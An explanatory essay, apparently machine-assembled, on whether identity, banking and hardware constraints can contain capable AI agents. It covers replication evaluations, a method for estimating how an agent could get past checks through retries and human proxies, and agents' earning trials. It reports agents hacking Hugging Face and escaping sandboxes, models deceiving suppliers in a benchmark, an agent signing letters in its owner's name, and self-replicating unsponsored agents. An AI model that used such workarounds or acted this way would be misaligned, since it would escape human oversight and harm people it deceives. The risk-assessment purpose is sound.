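# Can physical, legal and financial bottlenecks contain a capable AI agent?

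## The question, and what a constraint can do to an agent

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. It writes and runs code, browses websites, sends email and uses any online service that gives it an account. It depends on other people for almost everything else it might need, including the machine it runs on, the bank account that pays for the machine, and someone to sign for a parcel. In 2023, researchers began to test how far this dependence would protect people from an agent with a harmful goal, whether the goal came from a criminal or from a fault in training. Banks, cloud companies and governments now face the same question in practice.

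### What an agent can do, and what it lacks

A language model by itself only produces text. A second program, the scaffold, turns the text into actions. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used a simple design that is still recognisable in today's agents. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model reasons in writing and picks an action. The scaffold then executes the action on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck.

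The usual measure of what such a system can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. In late 2023 the best models almost never finished software tasks that take a person an hour. By mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

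A horizon of a week refers to tasks that would take a person a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The person in the comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor, who knows little about the project, and most of the tasks are software problems with a clear test of success.

Where no such test exists, agents do worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

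A capable agent is an AI system that plans and carries out long tasks through software at least as well as a skilled remote worker. The best systems of late 2026 meet this definition for much well-specified software work but fall short on work that depends on judgment. Anyone assessing a safeguard should probably assume that this shortfall will close, because a safeguard that relies on it won't work for long at the present rate of improvement.

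Even an agent with no such weaknesses would lack a body and a legal identity, which human remote workers take for granted. It cannot stand at a counter or handle a test tube, and it has no passport, tax number or name under which a court could summon it. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that the systems for deciding who may act and who is accountable were designed for human principals or predictable machines, and that nobody has rethought them for agents.

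An agent also has no bank account unless someone opens one for it. Two industry leaders told a banking conference in June 2026 that banks had built their fraud and identity controls without software customers in mind (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Controls made for people may turn away an honest agent and overlook a dishonest one. An agent can create a crypto wallet without identifying itself to anyone, and whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the digital money in it. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because operators can still shut down the model or the servers it relies on. An agent owns no hardware, and it is only a set of files until it runs on someone else's computer.

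A constraint is anything an agent needs from a person, institution, machine or physical process but may get late, in short supply or not at all. A workaround is another way to get the same resource. The agent might buy a service that includes it, commit fraud, steal, or go to a more lenient provider or country. It might also use a human proxy, a person who acts for it when a task requires a body, a signature or a legal identity. Someone can be a proxy without knowing it. For example, a courier might collect a package for an employer he has met only by email, unaware that the employer is software.

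### Four effects

A constraint can stop an agent, slow it, raise its costs or expose it. An airline stops a traveller who has no passport from boarding an international flight, even if he offers to pay more for the seat. A planning office slows a family that wants a bigger kitchen by delaying the builders for two months, but the family still gets the same kitchen. A landlord raises costs for a newcomer with no credit history by asking for six months' rent in advance. A pawnshop exposes a thief when it pays him cash for a stolen watch but copies his identity card, so the police can later identify him.

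The same requirement can have several of these effects, depending on which agent faces it. An identity check may stop an agent that has no person to present. If the agent pays someone to pass the check, its project becomes more expensive and there is a witness. The effect of delay is harder to judge. If an agent does a week's work in a day, a two-month wait for an application takes up a larger share of its project than of a human's, and the agent loses most of its speed advantage. But an agent needs few resources to wait, and it can try other things in the meantime. The delay matters mainly if a deadline, a rival or an investigator arrives before it ends.

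Exposure is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the agent still gets what it wanted. It matters because the agent can lose it later. A provider can close the account for a rented server, and the agent can also lose its email addresses, its bank access and any person working for it. A trace left at sign-up therefore remains a risk to the agent for as long as it depends on what it signed up for. A trace can also link accounts to each other. If forty accounts share one payment card, an investigator who finds one of them may find them all.

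A failed attempt is different from fatal discovery, which ends the whole effort. An agent can recover from a rejected application by sending another, but not from an event that leads its developer, its cloud provider and the police to look for every copy. Even if each step looks safe on its own, the risk of fatal discovery adds up. If each of 50 steps carried an independent 2% chance of it, the agent would get through all of them only about 36% of the time.

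All this depends on somebody reading the records and having the power to act on them, and often nobody does. One gap that *AI Identity* identifies is that confidence in the governance of agents is nearly double the actual coverage of monitoring.

### Who stands behind the agent

People who argue about constraints often picture different agents. A sponsor is a person or firm that willingly lends an agent its money, accounts and legal standing. An agent may have no sponsor, it may misuse resources that a sponsor lent it for another purpose, or it may have a sponsor who wants what it is doing. The same bank rules have a different effect in each case.

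Theorists give the most attention to the agent with no sponsor. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a system that acquires and spends enough to keep itself going "without a fixed human sponsor". Its income must cover the cost of running the model, storage and outside services. It uses the surplus to rent new machines and copies itself onto them, so losing any one machine matters little. Some technologists see dependence on a sponsor as a defect to fix. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for example, proposes financial tools for agents on the grounds that without them agents "remain dependent on human sponsors".

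An agent could reach this condition without escaping from anyone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about agents whose owners die while the agents go on earning into their own wallets and paying for their own computing. Such an agent stops if its money runs out, but anyone can restart it with a small payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that keep running unsupervised after an organisation believes it has decommissioned them, and whose actions can still be attributed to that organisation. These are scenarios, and AISI, which tested models released up to October 2025, had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The scenarios also assume that the agent can find computing power that no identifiable operator can switch off, an assumption that the crypto survey's warning about shutdown puts in doubt. Without such computing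 power, the agent remains fully subject to the constraints.

An agent that misuses a sponsor's resources starts from a far better position, because the sponsor has already passed the identity checks, signed the contracts and paid for the machines. The remaining obstacles are mostly the sponsor's own security and attention. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. None of these attacks required an agent to open a bank account or rent a server. The agents did not stay hidden, though, and members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to understand the Hugging Face attack and prevent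 others like it.

When an agent has a willing sponsor, the arrangement is open and usually legitimate. In September 2026, the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an agent can hold. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), Ant verifies which agent is using the account and monitors its activity in real time, and the business that deployed the agent can intervene. Ant also covers the full loss if a malicious prompt fools the agent or the agent misunderstands an instruction. The agent therefore has an account, but a firm with legal standing still backs it.

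The sponsoring firm's power to intervene is reassuring if the firm is honest and paying attention. If the sponsor is itself the source of the harmful goal, that power protects nobody, and the agent faces roughly the constraints that the sponsor would face acting alone. The agent's lack of legal identity no longer limits it, but the remaining constraints may still be severe. A criminal gang, for example, would also struggle to obtain scarce chips.

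An agent can also gain or lose a sponsor. A sponsored agent may outlive its owner, and an unsponsored one may find a person who sympathises with it or wants the money. This limits what any single case can prove. A bank's refusal to serve an agent without papers is evidence about unsponsored agents, but says very little about an agent whose employer opened the account.

### Where the question came from

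The question took its modern form in tests of autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources and runs new copies of itself without human help. METR, until then called ARC Evals, published the best-known early set in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues asked whether an agent could do four things on its own:

- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
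- install its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, on new machines and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy fails and switch to another.

They left out the ability to break free of the developer because they wanted a threshold that would bound the risk even if someone leaked or stole the weights. They worried that thousands or millions of copies, running for years outside human control, could do damage even with crude methods such as blackmail or paying people to commit crimes.

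The team built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small open model, and the researchers believed nearly all were easier than replicating in the real world. Human overseers reviewed actions with outside effects. When a model refused a task, they edited the refusal into a willing reply, because the test measured only ability.

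Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, covering only four of the tasks, among them making a phone call and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. No agent set up a working Bitcoin wallet, though one created a wallet and then repeatedly failed to access its credentials. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) explains that evaluators include this task because acquiring resources such as computing power is a key part of self-replication. The researchers judged all four agents "far from capable" of autonomous replication, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation.

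Those models were far weaker than today's. Success rates on AISI's simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. The 2023 results are outdated as a measure of what agents can do now.

They remain instructive because constraints had so little to do with the outcome. A Bitcoin wallet requires no identity document, and the agents failed anyway. They repeated commands that had already failed, invented results and lost track of passwords. Outside obstacles appeared only occasionally. A security check deterred one agent from signing up with a web host, and an overseer ended another agent's browsing session when the agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Because agents often failed to open accounts, the researchers in effect acted as the sponsor, supplying accounts for most tasks, including a cloud computing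 account, and a debit card for one task.

The early tests mostly measured agents' skill, with the constraints partly removed. As agents became more skilled, the obstacles outside them became clearer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) placed the remaining gap in passing identity verification, keeping copies running robustly and getting past realistic security. RepliBench, a later suite of replication tests, examined some of those obstacles directly.

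There are two broad positions on physical, legal and financial bottlenecks. One is that they contain AI agents. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), for example, argues that an AI system can improve itself no faster than the slowest physical test its improvements must pass. The other is that agents can get around them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that shutting down servers no longer works once an agent can copy itself reliably.

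## How to test whether a constraint would hold

Neither position can be right about every constraint. An agent that needs one rented computer for a month faces different obstacles from one that needs ten thousand chips. A useful test therefore takes one goal at a time and asks how likely the agent is to reach it, how long it would take and what it would cost. The procedure is:

1. State the goal and how much of each resource it requires.
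2. List the steps that someone may refuse.
3. Work out what each check really verifies.
4. List the workarounds.
5. Estimate the price, time and risk of fatal discovery of each workaround.
6. Combine the estimates.

### Listing the steps

The agent's goal should first specify a quantity, because quantity often decides which checks apply. A cloud company might rent one chip to anyone with a working payment card, but require a contract and a credit check before renting out a thousand. "Run eight chips for six months" is specific enough to assess, unlike "get computing power". The goal should also include any deadline and whether the agent has a sponsor.

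Engineers have a standard method for producing the list of steps, called fault tree analysis. They start from an accident and work backwards, asking at each stage what must have happened just before. They join branches with an AND if all of them must happen, or an OR if any one is enough. They stop when every branch ends in an event whose probability someone can estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use. UK AISI's *RepliBench* uses a modified version to break down autonomous replication.

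Here the "accident" is the agent reaching its goal. To keep a server running, for example, an agent needs money AND a hosting account. It can open the account itself OR find a person who will.

Deciding how finely to divide the steps takes judgment. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate it. They leave out steps that would help but aren't necessary, and they avoid steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, which would count the same obstacle twice. They also warn that every split may omit a route that an expert judging the whole step would have allowed for.

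Overlooking alternative routes to a goal can make an agent's estimated chance of success much too low. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) divided ten tasks into milestones. They estimated the chance of finishing each task by multiplying the success rates at its milestones, then compared the estimates with 100 complete runs. The estimates were consistently too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the true rate lay outside the margin of error. When the researchers counted only runs that had passed every milestone in order, this was true of just one task. The estimates had missed runs in which agents finished by other routes. An assessor who lists the steps an agent must take will tend to make the same mistake and overrate the constraints, so it helps to ask whether the agent could do without each step.

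### What a check verifies

People usually describe a check by its purpose, as when a bank says it knows its customers. But an agent only has to satisfy the procedure, which may establish much less.

| What the check examines | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key or password | The customer holds the key | Who or what the customer is |
| A document | The document looks genuine or matches a record | Whether the customer is the person it names |
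| A live face | The face on camera resembles the one on the document | Whether the video is real, and whether the person is acting for someone else |
| Physical presence | A human being was at a certain place | Who sent that person |
| An institution's standing | A known organisation answers for the customer | Whether the organisation knows what the customer is doing |

The table also helps with the list of workarounds, because workarounds are most likely to exist where a check leaves a gap. For example, an agent could use a human proxy to pass a check on physical presence.

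Each workaround then needs an estimate of its price, the time it would take and the risk of fatal discovery. The price should cover failed attempts as well as the successful one, and the time should include waiting for other people. The risk is the hardest to estimate because it depends on who would learn of a failure, what else they could connect it to and whether they would act.

Little is known about these quantities, and a single estimate doesn't show that uncertainty. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. To test whether one of their reviewers would notice bad numbers, they also falsified three of the twelve estimates they sent him, and he objected to all three.

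### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent tries several routes past the same obstacle together, and route j works with probability p_j. The agent fails only if every route fails. Route j fails with probability 1 − p_j, and if the routes are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these numbers. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

1 − ∏(1 − p_j)

If an agent can try three independent routes that work 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. But sometimes trying one route exposes the agent and closes the others. Murray and colleagues treat this case separately, as a choice of one route. The agent's best chance is then 30%, the success rate of its best route.

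Repeated attempts need a different formula. Let each attempt succeed with probability s and bring fatal discovery with probability d. Otherwise nothing changes and the agent can try again. Call the chance of eventually getting through P. The agent may succeed at once, with probability s. Or it may end up back where it started, with probability 1 − s − d, and from there its chance is P again. So:

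P = s + (1 − s − d)P

Moving the P terms to one side gives P(s + d) = s, and hence:

P = s/(s + d)

The average number of attempts, N, follows in the same way. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − s − d it faces the same expected number again. So N = 1 + (1 − s − d)N, which gives:

N = 1/(s + d)

This average counts attempts until one succeeds or is discovered. Multiplying it by the price and duration of one attempt gives the average cost and time of the step. If the agent must pass every step in a chain, P for the whole chain is the product of the P values for each step.

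In an illustrative example with invented numbers, each attempt an agent makes to pass a check has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of fatal discovery. If the agent keeps trying until one of these happens, it passes with probability 0.05/0.06, or 83%, and the process takes about 17 attempts on average. Its chance of passing six such checks in a row is 33%.

One step takes under a day if each attempt takes an hour, but over four years if each attempt takes three months, as an application to a public office might. An agent with one year could make only four of these longer attempts, which would give it an 18% chance of passing.

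A check that turns away 95% of attempts sounds strong, but it protects little where retries are cheap and safe. The agent's chance of getting through depends on how s compares with d, and not on s alone:

| Success per attempt | Fatal discovery per attempt | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing six steps | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 33% | 17 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 89% | 20 |
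| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 56% | 91 |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 2% | 10 |

An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts is more likely to complete six steps than one that succeeds on 5%, if the first agent's failures are a tenth as likely to expose it. When a provider rejects an application and doesn't follow up, it in effect lets the agent try again safely. Investigating some rejected applications could do more to contain the agent than rejecting a few more.

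The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. If s could be from 2% to 10% and d from 0.2% to 3%, the chance of passing six steps ranges from 0.4% to 89%. An assessment with a range that wide is mainly useful for showing which input to measure.

### What a failure erases

Multiplying the values of P assumes that the agent keeps its progress when it fails. If it fails at the fifth step, for example, it still has the accounts it obtained in the first four. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this assumption matters. An agent with B attempts in all and a small chance p of passing each of k steps finishes with probability roughly (Bp)^k/k! if it keeps its progress. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the probability is roughly Bp^k, which is far smaller when B is large.

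In the illustrative example, an agent that keeps its progress after each failure has a one in three chance of completing all six steps before a fatal discovery. An agent that had to start again after every failure would need six successes in a row, each with a 5% chance, and would finish in time about once in 670,000 efforts. Few real failures erase all progress. But if a bank's refusal led the email provider and the cloud company to close the agent's accounts too, its chance of finishing would fall a long way towards one in 670,000.

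Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure also affects how to read a test that it has failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. If failures erase all progress, the results support the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

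### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but s is usually an average over cases that differ. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models attempt each of 45 auditing tasks eight times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28% of its attempts. With that chance on every task, it would have passed about 93% of the tasks at least once, but it passed only 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of its attempts. With that chance on every task, it would almost never have failed all eight attempts at a task, but it did on 13% of them. Similarly, in *Bank-World* (2026), one model passed six of 25 banking tasks on all eight attempts and never passed eight others.

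*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains the pattern.

This 2025 paper shows that the chance of failing every attempt at any single problem falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows, but the average of that chance across problems of differing difficulty can fall much more slowly.

An average s of 5% for a constraint could mean that every bank accepts one application in twenty, or that one bank in twenty accepts every application. In the second situation, an agent that keeps applying to the same bank has a 5% chance of ever getting through, not 83%. The error would show up as successes that come early and then stop, which recording results separately for each provider would reveal. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) corrects for it by calculating the chance of repeated failure for each case before taking the average.

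Dependence between different steps, by contrast, helps the agent. If one convincing sponsor would get the agent through all six steps or none of them, the agent's chance of passing the chain is 83%, rather than the 33% it would be if the steps were independent. Testers could detect this dependence by looking at whether agents that pass one check pass the others far more often than agents in general do. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". Checking this assumption is laborious, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

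When providers share their suspicions through fraud databases, each failed attempt makes the next one riskier. Suppose the risk of fatal discovery in the example starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt. The chance of passing one step then falls from 83% to 43%, and the chance of passing six falls to under 1%. An assessor would see providers that the agent had never approached refuse it, sooner each time.

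Many copies trying at once can make the estimate wrong in either direction. If ten copies work independently and one success is enough, the chance that at least one passes all six steps is 98%. If the discovery of one copy exposes them all, the extra copies mostly speed things up. If every copy also needs its own accounts, all ten get through about once in 56,000 efforts. Discoveries that come in bursts rather than singly would suggest that finding one copy exposes others. Copies of one model tend to write alike and make the same mistakes, which investigators can use to connect them.

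Delay also protects less when an agent can make several attempts at once. The four-year figure assumes one application at a time. If an agent sends 17 applications to different offices at once, then after three months it has a 49% chance of having passed safely and a 16% chance of fatal discovery. If neither happens, it can start again. A slow process therefore holds an agent back only if something limits the number of applications, such as a single office that handles them all.

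Routes that look separate may depend on the same company. If three ways of paying for a server each have a 50% chance of working, and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 88%. But if all three need approval from one card network, which grants it 60% of the time, the chance can't exceed 60%. Murray and colleagues deal with this by calculating the shared step once instead of counting it in every route. Tracing each route back to the firms that settle the payment and own the machines will usually reveal a shared dependency in advance. Otherwise, it becomes apparent when several accounts close on the same day.

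Tests in sandboxes, the sealed environments in which researchers run agents, can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A simulated bank has no fraud department, so the agent may look more capable than it is, and UK AISI cautions that an agent that succeeds at every component of replication could still fail at the whole task. Some models in its tests noticed the simulation and refused to continue, which makes them look less capable. Short tests also miss rare successes. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of failing twenty in a row, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that observing no successes does not imply a zero probability of success. The best check is to run a harmless step both in the sandbox and, with the provider's permission, on the real service, and to use the gap between the two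 results as a measure of the error.

Records of human criminals come from real banks and police, but they describe a different applicant. Jackson and colleagues list selective reporting among the weaknesses of incident data, and court files cover only people who were caught. A person who fears prison may give up after a few refusals, so the records contain little evidence of what happens on the two-hundredth attempt. A person can also walk into a branch, which makes some routes look easier than they would be for software. An assessor can spot the mismatch by comparing the number of attempts in the estimate with the number in the records. If the estimate assumes an agent will make more applications in a week than any known gang made in a year, the human figures for s and d no longer apply.

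## Money: earning it, being given it and stealing it

Most workarounds have a price. An agent also needs money simply to keep running, unless somebody else pays for the model and the machine.

### The cost of staying switched on

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a condition that an agent must meet to survive without a sponsor. Over some period, such as a week, the revenue it can expect must at least cover its costs:

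E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed.

Providers usually charge for a model by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, but records of real runs show the hourly cost. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models a computer, an email address, a bank account holding $300 and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, the seven agents used about $2,800 of model access, or $5.56 per agent per hour. They spent another $360 on real-world transactions, or 71 cents per agent per hour. An agent with these costs must earn about $150 a day to break even.

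Almost all of the seven agents spent most of their time asleep, one of them for over 40 hours in a row, so a busier agent would cost more. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, one agent worked for 24 hours and lost $447, although its balances fell by only $99.50. If the other $347.50 was spent on model use, the agent cost about $14.50 an hour to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a lower figure from the Chinese developer MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations.

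| Agent | Model cost per hour | Model cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, developer's figure | $1 | $720 |
| Average of the seven Bottleneck Labs agents | $5.56 | $4,000 |
| The single busy Bottleneck Labs agent | about $14.50 | about $10,400 |

An agent can meet the break-even condition on average and still run out of money before enough income arrives. At the seven agents' rate of spending, $300 lasts two days. They kept going for three days only because the company paid for the model separately.

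### Honest work

Freelancing seems a natural way for software that works like a skilled remote worker to earn money. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how well agents do freelance work, using 240 projects taken from the work of freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include animation, architectural drawings, data analysis and web apps. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

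When the index came out in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%.

The freelancers' projects were worth $632.60 on average, which allows a rough test of the break-even condition. Suppose that clients pay only for work they accept, and that an agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects. Its expected income per project is then its success rate times $632.60:

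| Model | Expected income per project | Most it could spend on model use |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $40 | $50 |

The testers set the spending limits high enough that most projects finished below them, so the true margins would be somewhat better. But many projects were worth less than the average. Half were worth $200 or less, and Fable 5's expected income from a $200 job was only $32. Income would also be irregular. With a success rate of 15.8%, an agent has an 18% chance of going unpaid for ten projects in a row while spending up to $1,500 on them.

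An agent could improve its odds of making a profit by choosing which jobs it takes. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. The index offers some support for this, because success rates did not fall on jobs that take humans longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, and a client may still pay as if the work had taken hours.

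But the agent would have to recognise which jobs it had done well, and software is poor at that. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge would deliver about two bad jobs for every good one, and clients could leave bad reviews.

An agent would also have to find clients, which the index doesn't test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job.

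Clients can rent the same models that an agent runs on, so an agent selling routine work competes with its customers' own AI subscriptions. The market for such work is also shrinking. Upwork told investors in 2026 that AI was hitting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms. Entry-level projects there fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. Contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90% in the first quarter, but average income per contract fell by 13%.

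This kind of competition pushes the price of a job towards the cost of running the model that does it. For many tasks, the price is already below the cost of the best models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks are not worth the cost of Fable 5.2. Cheaper models fail more often. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions a builder who reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts. That is $1.19 an hour, enough to pay for MiniMax's model but not for either of the other two in the first table.

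### Keeping shop

Agents have done best at running small shops, at least in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee for the site. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. If the agent can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Otherwise its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

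GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 table with an average of $15,515, a profit of about $41 a day, though a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year. The score leaves out the cost of running the model, which writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. Each $10 charged per million output tokens would cut the year's profit by $600 to $1,000, not counting any charge for input tokens.

The simulation may overstate how much some models could earn. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. GPT-6 Sol's $14,428 was second only to Astra's result. A real supplier could stop deliveries or sue.

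Other models may do worse in the simulation than they would in a real shop. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

Real shops have been harder to run. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money over time, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The two companies then upgraded the agent. A year after the project began, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

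Petersson's company, Andon Labs, builds such agents, and its machines had a lot of help. They stood in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, near their customers, and *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that Andon Labs' staff would restock them for a fee. When about 25 journalists at *Fortune* magazine sent one agent dozens of requests, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and bought everything in a rush the night before the deadline. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café with human staff.

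In late 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested AI agents without captive customers. Three leading models each invented and ran five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, but the rules banned unsolicited messages. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of model use. At the hourly rate in the Bottleneck Labs trial, model use would have added about $6,400 to the losses.

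Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. One of its businesses, which prepared energy-code reports for builders, took in $316 and recovered about 70% of what it spent. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. Every sale came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At a rate closer to 4%, the best of these businesses might have made a profit before model costs. But the trial was short and ran in the weeks before Christmas.

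Access to a bank account did not limit any of the 15 businesses, because Andon Labs had supplied one, but they were short of customers. Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, ran into the same problem in 2026 with an agent called Cass, which she built with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave it email, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without being shown how. Fry's team then told it that they would erase its memory unless it sold something by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline and pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London, but it earned nothing.

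A seller's anti-bot checks did stop Cass on a smaller errand, which was to buy 50 paperclips. It found a bargain but couldn't complete the purchase, and it used more than $100 of model access in the attempt. Cass had less trouble using someone else's identity. After reporting a pothole, as instructed, it also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her name.

Cass was also easy to steal from. Fry messaged it from another number, posing as an engineer, and claimed that only full disclosure could save its memory. Cass handed over its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. Anyone who can trick an agent into revealing its keys can also empty its crypto wallet, and no bank will reverse the transfer.

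### Gifts and speculation

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a crypto wallet, gained far more from people's curiosity. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, launched it in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin that year. Someone else then created a meme coin, a digital token whose price depends almost entirely on attention, and the chatbot promoted it. The chatbot's holdings of such tokens came to be worth more than $1 million on paper.

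An agent that is given money avoids most of the difficulties of earning it honestly, because it needs no product, and givers don't need refunds or have to check who owns the wallet. But the famous case is weak evidence of an agent's chances, since nobody writes about the chatbots that asked for money and got none. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, most agents of this type have a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, and a change in a platform's rules can end it. Selling a large holding of a meme coin also tends to drive its price down, so the sale can raise much less than the holding appeared to be worth.

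Speculation on a chatbot also requires an audience, which is awkward for an agent with something to hide. Truth Terminal's followers could read what it wrote and watch its wallet. An agent could hide its real purpose from its followers, but many more people would be studying its behaviour than if it earned the same amount quietly.

A developer might instead fund an agent as an investment. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes copies that deposit their earnings in a wallet shared with the developer, or that pay the developer part of their surplus. The paper predicts that such arrangements will appear before fully independent agents, because they give developers a reason to build the agents. A developer who shares the wallet can also stop the copies by withdrawing the money.

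The April 2026 paper acknowledges that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, and that high running costs are part of the reason. All the agents in these trials started with someone else's money, and most also used someone else's bank account.

### Theft and fraud

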